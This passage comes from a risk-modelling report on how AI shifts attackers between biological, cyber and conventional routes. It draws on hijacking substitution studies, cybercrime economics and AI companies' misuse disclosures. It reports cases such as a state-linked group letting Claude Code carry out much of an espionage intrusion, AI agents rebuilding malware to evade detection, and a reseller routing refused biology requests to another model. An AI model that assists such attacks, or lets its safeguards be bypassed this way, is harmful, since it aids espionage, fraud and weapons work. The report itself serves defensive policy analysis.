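The factor of 5 depends on the true chance of success, and the factor of 2.2 depends on what the group believes. If AI improved the group's real chances without the group noticing, successful attacks would rise only fivefold. If the group believed exaggerated claims about AI but gained nothing from using it, successful attacks would still rise by a factor of 2.2, because the group would try more often. They would also rise by a factor of 2.2 if an AI model cut the cost of the attack from 10 to 6 without making it more likely to work.

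Now suppose AI also raises the chance of success with a cyberattack from 30% to 90%. Cyberattacks become the best option, with a utility of 14. Their share rises to 54.3%, the conventional share falls to 44.5%, and the biological share falls to 1.2%. Biological attempts are almost as rare as they were before AI, but successful ones are still 5.6 times as common because each attempt is more likely to work. A developer who tested only the biological capability would have predicted an elevenfold increase in successful biological attacks.

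AI may well help attackers much more on some routes than on others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 completed it. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in the more recent of its two evaluations. In the laboratory trial with novices, by contrast, mid-2025 models had no clear effect on how many people completed the core tasks. The comparison is loose because the models are from different dates and neither test measures success in a real attack.

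### Switchers and newcomers

The list needs a "no attack" option, again with a utility of zero, to separate substitution from entry. The table shows what 10,000 groups like this one would choose.

| | Biological | Cyber | Conventional | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 103 | 925 | 8,352 | 620 |
| Biological success raised to 5% | 225 | 914 | 8,248 | 613 |

Of the 122 additional groups that choose a biological attack, 104 would otherwise have bombed, 11 would have carried out a cyberattack and 7 would have done nothing. The total chance of an attack rises only from 93.8% to 93.9%, so counting attacks alone would not reveal the change. But successful biological attacks rise from about one to eleven. Roughly four of the ten additional successes come from groups that would have chosen biology anyway, nearly six from groups that would otherwise have used bombs or cyberattacks,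 and less than half of one from groups that would have done nothing.

If AI raises cyber success as well, the total chance of an attack rises to 96.8%. More groups enter because cyber is now a much better option, but they are still few compared with the thousands that switch from bombing to cyber.

Entry looks unimportant here mainly because these groups have already organised themselves to attack. To represent a population in which only one person in 100,000 attempts an attack, we had to set the value of not attacking at about 71. The same improvement still multiplies biological attempts by 2.2, but nearly all the additional attempts come from people who would otherwise have done nothing. This is because the logit rule draws those attempts from the other options in proportion to their shares, and almost everyone in this population chooses not to attack. An analyst therefore can't use the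 model to determine whether AI will mostly lead existing attackers to switch routes or lead new people to attack. That depends on how close various people already are to attacking, which has to be established from evidence.

### How far the results depend on invented numbers

The elevenfold figure depends heavily on λ, which sets how closely attackers' choices follow their utilities. The table below assumes that only a biological attack's chance of success changes, that attackers cannot choose "no attack", and that a successful biological attack kills a million people.

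| λ | Biological share before | Biological share after | Increase in successful biological attacks | Additional expected deaths per attack of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5 times | 13,333 |
| 0.05 | 17.4% | 20.5% | 5.9 times | 8,506 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 11 times | 1,091 |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 0.43% | 17 times | 204 |
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 0.012% | 37 times | 6 |

The relative increase is largest when attackers follow their utilities closely, even though the absolute increase is smallest in that case. Hardly any of these attackers choose biology beforehand, so even a 37-fold increase adds few deaths. Reporting only the multiplier could make the least dangerous case look like the worst.

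How much the group values success matters just as much. With λ at 0.2, a group that valued a successful biological attack at 20 instead of 100 would hardly change its choices, and successful attacks would rise 5.9-fold, little more than the direct effect of better odds. If the group valued success at 500, biology would become its best option. Biology's share would rise from 2.4% to 57%, and successful attacks would rise about 120-fold.

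### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Real attackers sometimes switch routes, and the most studied case is one in which governments made a route harder. In early 1973, American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors. Landes's *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* reports that the share of hijackers caught rose from 60% in 1972 to 100% in 1973–76, while hijackings fell substantially. He estimated that without mandatory screening and the higher risk of capture, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings in those four years, when 11 took place.

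A count of hijackings can't show what would-be hijackers did instead. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied several kinds of transnational terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds, and tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers hold hostages in a building) increased. In the long run, stronger embassy defences reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations.

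CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, gives pooled effect sizes from a 2006 review of such studies. On average, airport security reduced hijackings by about 6.25 per period and increased other terrorist attacks by about 6.8. Both changes were statistically significant, but the change in total attacks was not. Taken at face value, these results mean that attackers replaced almost all of the prevented hijackings with other attacks.

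The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Four of the five hijacking studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely analysed the same events and don't independently confirm each other. There was also no comparison group without the policy, so other attacks may have increased for unrelated reasons. *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (Clauset, Heger and colleagues, 2010) uses the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians to argue that competition between groups and their relationship to public opinion also affect whether they resort to terrorism. An analyst who considers only the government's countermeasures may mistake these influences for substitution.

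Even if attackers replace every prevented attack with another, the harm can change. According to *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001), attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, but the assassinations that replaced them killed embassy staff away from the protected buildings. Sandler concluded in an article from the US National Science Foundation that there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people.

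### Hijackers who did not switch

Criminologists use "displacement" to mean the movement of crime to other places, targets or methods. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) provides some evidence that displacement was limited in the case of hijackings. The paper applies a hazard model, which estimates how quickly one attempt follows another, to more than 800 attempted hijackings worldwide up to 1985. The percentages below follow from the model's coefficients for the security measures of early 1973.

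| Kind of hijacking | Attempts | Change in the rate of attempts | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | Yes |
| From US airports | 265 | −80% | Yes |
| From other airports | 556 | −48% | Yes |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | No |
| Not terrorist | 700 | −63% | Yes |

The hijacking rate abroad fell by about half, whereas it would have risen if hijackers had simply moved from American airports to foreign ones. This doesn't prove that nobody moved, because other countries soon installed metal detectors too.

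Most of the hijacking attempts had no terrorist motive, and many of these hijackers wanted passage to Cuba or a ransom. Kidnapping a diplomat would not have helped someone reach Cuba, so much of the fall in hijackings was probably not offset by other kinds of terrorism. The substitution that Enders and Sandler found concerns a smaller, more committed group.

The measures may have deterred terrorists about as much as other hijackers. Dugan and her co-authors concluded that they deterred only the other hijackers, but their data, which include only 123 terrorist attempts, don't establish this. The 95% interval for the effect on terrorists runs from a fall of 76% to a rise of 17%, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

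The study also describes a real case where attempts and the chance of success changed together, as in the elevenfold example, but here both fell. For flights from US airports, the estimated chance that a hijacking succeeded fell from 30% to 5%, and the rate of attempts fell by 80%. Together, these changes imply a fall of about 97% in successful hijackings. An analyst who held attempts constant would have predicted a fall of 83%. The calculation is rough because the two estimates come from separate statistical models and a US agreement with Cuba on hijacking took effect at about the same time.

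Attackers also seem to respond to what they can see. Stricter passenger screening, introduced a year before the metal detectors, did not reduce hijacking attempts on US flights. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers may have been more aware of the metal detectors, which were visible and well publicised. By the same reasoning, publicity about what an AI model can do might affect attempts at misuse more than the model's actual usefulness does.

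Successful attacks can attract new attackers. In November 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline, parachuted out and was never found, and a series of similar hijackings followed. An earlier study by Holden, summarised by Dugan and her co-authors, estimated that each successful extortion hijacking in the United States between 1968 and 1972 led to two more attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days. It found no such effect for failed attempts. If AI-assisted attacks followed this pattern, new attackers would appear in bursts after a publicised success rather than as soon as a capable model became available.

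### When a route becomes easier

Attackers may respond less strongly to AI, which makes routes easier, than they did to metal detectors, which made a route harder. A hijacker who can't get a gun onto an aircraft has to change his plan or give up, but a bomber whose bombs still work can keep using them for years after a new option appears.

Some attackers adopt new methods quickly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that Mexican cartels carried out only five drone attacks in 2020 but 107 the following year. They carried out 233 in 2022, and another 260 in just the first six months of 2023. These figures don't show whether the drones replaced guns and bombs or added to them. Drones also suited what the cartels were already doing, so the case is weak evidence of how readily a group would adopt a weapon that serves a different purpose.

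Economic theory gives another reason why an easier route need not draw attackers away from the others. In Enders and Sandler's 2001 model, a terrorist group divides limited resources between legal activities, such as propaganda, and terrorism. It then divides the terrorism budget among kinds of attack so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. Making one kind of attack more expensive pushes the group towards the others. If AI made one kind cheaper, that would pull resources towards it but would also free money and time. For example, a group that needed half as many people to run its online fraud could put the rest to work on something else.

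The logit model can't represent complements, which are kinds of attack that rise or fall together, because improving one option in the model always reduces the shares of the others. Enders and Sandler's 1993 data contained complements as well as substitutes. For example, metal detectors reduced both hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. AI-assisted cybercrime and violent attacks could also be complements, because profits from the cybercrime could pay for an attack, although most people who make money from cybercrime probably don't want to carry one out.

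### Why biology and cyber are poor substitutes

In *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article, Enders explains that when one type of attack becomes harder to carry out, rational terrorists will move to "other similar types of attacks". Kidnapping and hijacking are similar because both yield hostages, publicity and a chance to bargain, and both require armed people willing to threaten others. A biological attack and a cyberattack have much less in common.

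Cyberattacks and biological attacks usually serve different aims. The money-seeker in the earlier example put no value on a successful biological attack, so raising its chance of success from 1% to 5% would leave his utility at −10 and his choice unchanged. A lone actor who wants as many deaths as possible would gain little from stealing passwords. Some cyberattacks, such as sabotage of a power grid, could cause physical harm, which makes them closer substitutes for a violent attack than fraud is.

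The routes also require different skills. A ransomware group has programmers and people who can launder money, but perhaps nobody who has worked in a laboratory. AI may weaken this barrier by supplying knowledge that a group lacks. However, Kempkey and her co-authors point out that fighters in war zones learn things that openly available AI can't teach, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and evade countermeasures. A lack of practical laboratory skill could similarly hold back a hacker who wanted to turn to biology. AI can do much more of the work in a cyberattack, which takes place on computers, so moving from biology to cyber might be easier than the reverse.

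Better cyber capabilities draw fewer attackers away from biology when different groups consider different routes. If groups can also choose not to attack, and a biological attack has a 5% chance of success, raising the chance of success for a cyberattack to 90% reduces biological attempts by 48% among groups that would consider every route. If only one in ten of the groups interested in biology would also consider cyber, the reduction across all of them is about 4%. An analyst who assumes every attacker considers the same options could therefore greatly overestimate how much cybercrime diverts people from biological attacks.

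Attackers probably switch routes more within a field than between fields. A ransomware gang can attack larger companies with much the same staff and software, and a group already working on one biological agent can change to another. Models of AI misuse that treat these options as unrelated probably lose more accuracy than models that ignore switching between biology and cyber.

### Recent models of AI misuse

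No published model from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare biological and cyber routes for the same AI-assisted attacker. The closest is probably Anterola and colleagues' proposed method for setting common safety thresholds across AI companies. For each pathway, meaning a kind of attack by a kind of attacker, they apply the product formula with and without AI, then add up the differences.

They apply the method to cyber and biological misuse, setting the number of attempts separately for each pathway. In their central cyber calculation, AI adds attempts and, for the less well-resourced attackers, also raises the chance of success. All the values are their own illustrative assumptions. They found too little evidence to calculate a threshold for biology. The equations don't include attackers switching between pathways, so adding up the pathways can count switchers twice, as with SaferAI's nine models.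 The two fields also use different units of harm, so their results can't be compared directly.

Other recent work has the same structure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from a model's capabilities to harm separately for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction, without estimating probabilities. Kempkey and colleagues do consider AI's effect on attempts, and judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate of terrorist attacks, because it widens the pool of capable people and improves their plans. But they judge only the direction of each change, not its size, and they don't model interactions between pathways. A higher attempt rate in their analysis could come from newcomers or from terrorists who have changed methods.

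Connecting the existing biological and cyber models would not fill this gap, because the GovAI model groups attackers by education and SaferAI's models group them by resources. To model a choice between the routes, an analyst would need biological and cyber estimates for the same people, and would also need to know what those people believe about their chances and how much they want each result.

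## What cybercriminals and known AI misusers have done

Cybercriminals provide the best available evidence of how attackers choose, because they attack often and security companies record many of the attempts. The evidence on people who misuse AI is newer, and most of it comes from the companies that make the models.

### Attackers who reuse what works

Research has found that mass attackers, who go after any machine running a common program, exploited only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws listed in public databases. Much security advice assumes instead that someone will eventually exploit any weakness in a computer. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, proposed that mass attackers use so few flaws because writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) takes far more work than reusing one. They argued that a mass attacker therefore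 keeps his old exploit until it stops making money.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an exploit works on 100,000 computers and the attacker can earn 50 cents from each. A new exploit for the same computers would cost him $30,000. Building it immediately would gain him nothing, because he can already reach all of them. Once owners have patched 60% of the computers against the old exploit, the new one would win back 60,000 computers, worth $30,000, which is enough to cover its cost. If owners patch half of the still-vulnerable computers each year, he would wait about 16 months before building it.

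Allodi and his co-authors tested their model on pairs of successive attacks, using attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. An attacker who avoided work would mostly repeat the same attack, while one who used every weakness would often switch to another flaw in the same version of the program. Repeats were the most common kind of pair for all four types of software studied. A second attack became more likely to exploit a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days, and even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), had put the life of an exploit at two years.

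The clearest exception involved two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, both of which attackers exploited widely. The code for the second exploit was essentially the first with different variable names, so writing it took almost no effort. This fits the theory well, although the researchers found the explanation only after seeing the result.

The records don't prove that attackers avoid effort. Only a few people may be able to write reliable exploits, with everyone else depending on them. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it hard to reconcile with the competitive underground markets for exploits. The data are from 2013 or earlier and cover only Symantec's customers. Symantec could record only attacks its products recognised, so new exploits may be missing. The model also excludes skilled groups that pursue a particular victim.

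If the theory is right, AI could change attackers' behaviour by making exploits cheaper. In the example, cutting the cost of the new exploit from $30,000 to $10,000 would make it worth building after about four months instead of 16, when owners had patched 20% of the computers. If the cost fell to zero, attackers would have no reason to leave a useful flaw alone, and the traditional assumption would be correct.

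### Attacks that have to scale

A criminal also has to find victims who are worth the effort. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Because scalable attacks reach far more people, a targeted attacker can compete only by choosing victims worth much more than average. He can do this only if a few people hold most of the value and he can tell who they are.

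Suppose a criminal can email a million people for $1,000, and one in 10,000 sends him $200. He takes in $20,000. If he instead spends $30 worth of time researching each person and succeeds with one in 50, each success costs him $1,500. He would lose money stealing $200 this way, but he could profit by stealing $50,000 from a company's accounts department. If AI did the research and wrote the email for $1 a person, with the same success rate, each success would cost $50, and it would become profitable to target ordinary people individually.

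*Security, Cybercrime and Scale* concludes that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense, because criminals must profit on average. So a laboratory demonstration that AI can carry out an attack doesn't show that criminals will use it.

Scammers can email many people at once, but somebody has to answer the replies. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats people whom the scammer pursues but who never pay as false positives. If each conversation takes $20 worth of time and a victim pays $2,000, the scammer loses money unless more than one in 100 of those who reply eventually pays. A well-known and implausible story helps him because sceptical people don't answer. If a chatbot could hold each conversation for $1, he would profit as long as more than one in 2,000 paid, so he could use a more believable story even if it drew more replies from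 people unlikely to pay.

If these arguments are right, criminals seeking money will adopt AI first where it saves labour on tasks they already do in bulk, and more slowly where their existing cheap tools still work.

### How criminal forums have taken up AI

Researchers can check that prediction against the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's large archive of posts from underground forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched the archive for discussions of AI that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They found 97,895 threads containing terms related to AI, analysed them by computer and read several thousand closely. They later added threads up to July 2026.

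Researchers considered two possible futures for AI in cybercrime. In the more dramatic one, called the Stand-Alone Complex, criminals sell AI systems that do the work of a whole gang. In the milder one, called vibercrime, people with little skill get AI to write their code, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. The researchers found little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime or helped many unskilled people enter it.

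Beginners had little use for AI-written code because they could already get ready-made scripts. They also valued the company and status that came with learning from other hackers, which a chatbot couldn't provide. Skilled programmers used AI much as programmers in ordinary jobs do, to check for errors and look up syntax. Sellers advertised "dark AI" products, supposedly without safeguards, and many people asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues saw very little discussion of whether these products were useful. Most users preferred mainstream models.

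AI made the most difference in work that criminals had already largely automated. They used it to manipulate search rankings, run fake social media accounts and write messages for romance scams. This roughly fits the economic arguments. A criminal who sends thousands of messages gains from cheaper writing, whereas one who downloads free attack scripts gains little from AI that can write new ones.

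The study covers forums used by the low-level underground and leaves out state groups and serious organised crime. People who have found a profitable use for AI may also keep quiet about it. The computer analysis found no more than 100 threads a month on the AI topics it identified, but it assigned no topic to 44% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI, so the true number is higher. Forum members began to mention Claude much more often in early 2026, although this interest is not evidence that the tool works.

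### The accounts Anthropic banned

AI companies can see what their users ask for, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports on misuse. Anthropic's figures for cyber misuse are unusually detailed. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue behind SaferAI's ransomware model, to classify what each user had asked for.

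| What the account holders used Claude for | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | about 700 | 84% |
| Developing malware | 560 | 67% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 54 | 6.5% |

Most of the misusers wanted help with preparation. Few used AI to make decisions inside a victim's network, although this became more common in the second half of the year. Four-fifths used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can run commands as well as write them.

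The researchers gave each account a risk score with up to 35 points for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 30 for impact. The product formula uses similar names for different quantities. In this score, "threat" covers how clear the user's bad intent was and how skilled he seemed, rather than how often people attempt attacks. The researchers also added the points instead of multiplying them, so an account with no impact could still score 70. The score may help investigators decide which account to look at first, but it doesn't measure expected harm.

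The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better detection could in principle explain all of it. The share would have risen by this much, with no change in what people were doing, if Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting riskier users had grown two and a half times relative to its chance for other users.

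### GTG-1002

One user reached the maximum score of 100. Anthropic calls this actor GTG-1002, suspects it is state-sponsored, and disclosed its espionage campaign in November 2025. The operators broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They connected Claude Code to existing security-testing programs and let it do much of the work, from finding weak points to collecting data. The operators set the overall direction and controlled the final extraction of the stolen files.

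GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's high score to how its operators linked the steps together, which let the AI go from one to the next without waiting for instructions.

The campaign fits an effort-avoiding attacker fairly well. Its operators relied largely on freely available tools and used AI to run them against more targets with less labour. How much they gained is harder to establish. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate, and they report general scepticism about whether such efficiency gains matter much. But a spy may accept a high failure rate if each attempt takes few resources and one good source of information makes up for many failures.

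### Cases by aim and route

Anthropic also publishes individual cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs fraudulently, and ransomware sold by someone with only basic coding skills. The fraud cases in the full version (Anthropic, 2025) include a shop for stolen payment cards and a chatbot for romance scams. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The table sorts examples from these and other Anthropic disclosures by what the users seemed to want.

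| Apparent aim | Route | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Data theft and extortion | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group; a Russian-speaking actor who sought $1.5–2.5 million for one set of stolen data |
| Money | Fraud | Fake dating apps, stolen payment cards, romance scams |
| Money | Political influence | A service that ran influence campaigns for several clients |
| Espionage | Cyberattack | GTG-1002; a Russian operation against more than 20 organisations; a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 |
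| Control of dissidents and minorities | Surveillance | Operations linked to authorities in China, Iran and Mali |
| Political protest | Cyberattack | A French-speaking activist who took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |
| Military advantage | Conventional weapons | Six cases: three in China, two in Russia, one in Yemen |
| Unclear | Biological research | Five cases |

The influence service shows why aim and route need separate columns. According to Anthropic, whoever ran it did so for money. An analyst who inferred a political motive from the content would have wrongly predicted how they would respond to a fall in price or a higher risk of arrest.

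In several of the criminal cases, attackers used one method or one break-in to reach many targets. The Russian-speaking actor took a method that had worked against one AI company and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty others in roughly four days. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and used it to reach about 200 of its customers. In each case, AI reduced the work per target, so the attacker could profit from targets that weren't worth much individually.

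The espionage cases suggest that AI is reducing two kinds of work that have opposite effects in the work-averse model. The Russian operation had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, which makes old tools last longer. The Chinese-speaking group used AI to look for unknown flaws in network equipment and collected more than a dozen possible flaws in one month, which makes new tools easier to develop. If both kinds of work become easier, attackers may keep their old methods and add new ones sooner. Either way, defenders could no longer count on the long pauses that Allodi and colleagues observed.

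Anthropic concludes from these cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The forum study found that beginners got little from AI, which seems to contradict this, but the two groups of people differ. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one was applying for jobs in offensive security. The French-speaking activist designed his own scanning tool. People like these may be much less experienced than a state agency's staff but still far more capable than a typical forum newcomer. The ransomware seller with basic coding skills is better evidence for Anthropic's claim, but one seller doesn't show that such people are common.

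### Weapons and biology

The groups in the six weapons cases seem to have used Claude to save labour on programmes they already had, and there is no sign that any of them took up weapons work because AI made it possible. Four groups used Claude to write software or specifications for weapons and military systems, and the other two used it to buy restricted goods or gather intelligence. Anthropic says that those developing weapons already had the relevant expertise and hardware. The Yemeni cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

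The biology cases are harder to interpret. Three concern research on viruses and two concern venoms or toxins, and in each case the work could support either medicine or weapons. The users were working scientists, some with links to state or military institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. They hid their locations, but Anthropic doesn't offer its service in some of the countries involved, so scientists there with harmless aims would have had to do the same. These cases therefore can't count as attempted biological attacks, but they show demand for AI among people with the training to do dangerous work, a group that a model based on lone novices leaves out.

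Some users also switched AI models when safeguards blocked their requests. One platform that resold access to Claude learned which biology requests Claude would refuse and sent those to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days. Another researcher used only older, weaker versions of Claude because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked his work. Anthropic judged that this greatly limited the help he received.

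### Violent attackers who consulted chatbots

A few people who carried out violent attacks are known to have consulted a chatbot first. In January 2025 a US soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a vehicle that then exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. He had written that he meant the attack as a wake-up call to the country, and police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. In May 2025 Guy Bartkus, who objected to bringing anyone into existence, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal authorities said he had used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives.

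Both men chose explosives, which terrorists had preferred long before chatbots existed. Neither attack looks like an attempt to kill as many people as possible, since one man wanted to send a message and the other picked a target that represented what he opposed. The police established that the men had asked a chatbot questions, but not whether the answers changed what they did. People who once would have used a search engine now often use a chatbot, so investigators will probably find such conversations more often even if AI has no effect on violence.

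### Who gets caught and which cases get published

An AI company sees misuse only on its own services. It has no record of what people do with models they download and run on their own computers, and several of the people Anthropic caught did part of their work this way. The surveillance system in Mali, for example, ran on local models. Its developer had used Claude only to help build it, so the system could continue to operate after Anthropic banned him.

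Detection also catches careless users more often than careful ones. Anthropic remarks that open malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, because skilled actors make their requests look innocent or spread them over many sessions. If 1,000 careless and 1,000 careful people misuse a model, and the company catches half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, its files will contain 500 careless and 50 careful people. An analyst who treated these files as a representative sample would conclude that 91% of misusers were careless, when the true figure is 50%.

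Similar distortions affect comparisons between routes. A request to write ransomware is easier to recognise than a request for a price quotation, even if the goods are for a weapons programme. Anthropic points out that each message in its Russian procurement case looked mundane. The company finds cases through intelligence partners and open sources as well as its own detection tools, so governments' interests may influence which actors it investigates, and operations by rival states could be over-represented.

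The company then decides what to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because there was enough detail to classify the users' methods, which probably leaves out people who tried something once and gave up. Hughes and colleagues say that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. An AI company might also have an incentive to understate misuse, since every published case is a failure of its safeguards.

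Analysts can't use the number of published cases as an attempt rate. To calculate one, they would need to know how many people misuse AI without being noticed and how many could have misused it but didn't. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues say the harm from AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

### How the pattern compares with the models

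Some patterns appear in several records with different biases, and those deserve more confidence.

| Type of attacker | What a choice model predicts | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Fraud and cyberattacks, mostly ones that scale | A good fit in the forums and in company reports |
| Avoids effort | Familiar tools, with AI doing routine work | A good fit, with some signs of faster change |
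| Wants casualties | The deadliest attack he thinks he can manage | Too few cases to judge |

The money-seeker in the earlier three-route example chose cyber more than 99% of the time, and real financially motivated misusers behave similarly. Nothing in Anthropic's published financial cases suggests that a criminal considered biology. This match is only weak support for the model, because hardly anyone would have predicted otherwise. A harder test would be to predict which kinds of fraud grow when AI makes them cheaper. The economic arguments do fairly well on this test, since they predict growth in bulk messaging and automated scams, where Hughes and colleagues found the most adoption.

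Attackers avoid effort, which explains behavior that a model based only on capability would not predict. AI could already help a beginner write an attack script, but beginners on the forums mostly ignored it because they already had scripts. SaferAI's cyber models estimate how much AI would help an attacker who uses it, so their estimates will be too high for people who see no reason to use it. But attackers can change their habits quickly once a new method is clearly better. One actor attacked thirty AI companies in four days after finding a method that worked.

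States fit none of the three types very well. A security service may want information or control over its citizens, and its salaried staff don't have to make a profit on each operation. Espionage, surveillance and weapons development make up a large part of Anthropic's recent cases. A model that includes only criminals and terrorists would therefore leave out a major group of misusers, even allowing for the company's choice of what to publish. A state agency is less likely than a criminal to give up because AI access becomes expensive, though it may be more worried about exposure.

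The records contain the least evidence about the attackers who could do the most harm. Nobody in Anthropic's biology cases is known to have wanted casualties, but this is weak evidence that such people are rare or that AI hasn't helped them. Righetti's central values imply that someone able to build and release an epidemic virus tries to do so about once every 115 years at present, and about once every 14 years in his AI scenario. At either rate, a few years without such an attempt would be unsurprising, even if companies detected every attempt.

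## Choosing safeguards when attackers' preferences are unknown

Developers must choose safeguards before anyone knows how many capable people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defence that works reasonably well whatever the attacker knows. A defender can handle uncertainty about what the attacker wants in the same way.

### The smallest worst case

In Brown and Cox's example of plans A and B, the defender doesn't know which plans the attacker can research beforehand, so she has to work with an uncertainty set instead of a single pair of attack probabilities. The expected deaths below, in millions, are calculated from their figures.

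| Defence | Attacker can research neither plan | Only B | Both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only, heavily | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Both, lightly | 0.12 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| A only, heavily | 0.6 | 0.612 | 0.45 | 0.612 |

For example, an attacker who can research both plans uses A 30% of the time and B 42% of the time, and never fails. If the defender has protected only B, plan A kills 1,000,000 people and plan B kills 100,000. The expected death toll is 0.3 × 1,000,000 + 0.42 × 100,000, or 342,000.

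Splitting the defence has the smallest worst case, but protecting only B would halve the deaths if the attacker can research neither plan. Splitting therefore risks 60,000 more deaths than necessary, compared with 198,000 for protecting only B. Protecting only A is worse than splitting in every column, so the defender can rule it out without knowing what the attacker can research.

Robust optimisation means choosing the action with the smallest maximum expected loss across an uncertainty set. If the set contains only one possibility, this gives the same answer as maximising expected utility.

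Brown and Cox also want governments to spend less effort guessing where terrorists will strike and more working out which investments would help infrastructure survive or recover from an attack. An electricity grid that can lose a substation without a blackout is safer from terrorists, storms and operators' mistakes. Such measures are attractive when attackers' aims are unknown because their benefit depends less on who attacks or why.

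### Paying for remote possibilities

A defender who looks only at the worst case may spend too much on preventing things that will almost certainly never happen. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. One would prevent $100 million of fraud every year. The other would prevent an epidemic costing $20 billion, if someone would otherwise cause one. Because the epidemic is the larger possible loss, a developer who compares only worst outcomes will choose the epidemic safeguard, even if the chance of such an epidemic is one in a million a year and the safeguard saves only $20,000 a year on average.

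Brown and Cox compare expected losses, using only probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. If the developer has good reason to think the chance of the epidemic is at most one in 1,000 a year, the largest expected loss from not preventing it is $20 million, so their rule favours the fraud safeguard. It would favour the epidemic safeguard only if the chance could be higher than one in 200.

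This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to set the upper limit. That is easier than giving a single best estimate, because the developer needs to know only whether the chance could exceed one in 200. But estimates of how often people would attempt such an attack differ by a factor of millions, so a cautious developer may never feel able to rule that out. She would then choose the epidemic safeguard every time, and the objection would still largely apply.

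### Weighting different kinds of attacker

A defender who has some idea of how likely each case is can compare expected deaths instead of worst cases. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the attacker can research neither plan, and a 10% chance of each of the other cases, protecting only B leads to about 100,000 expected deaths and splitting leads to about 125,000. Following the worst-case rule, which favors splitting, then adds about 25,000 expected deaths. If she thinks the cases are equally likely, splitting is better, with 136,000 expected deaths compared with 194,000.

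The defender can also weight attackers by what they want. The attacker in the example wants only to succeed. As before, one who wants as many deaths as possible switches to A if he sees that the defender has protected only B, for an expected toll of 300,000. Suppose that neither kind can research the plans. If w is the probability that she faces the kind who wants deaths, the expected deaths in millions are

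B only: 0.06 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w

Split: 0.12

Splitting is better if w is above 25%, so she only needs to judge whether w is above or below that figure.

### A taxonomy of capacities

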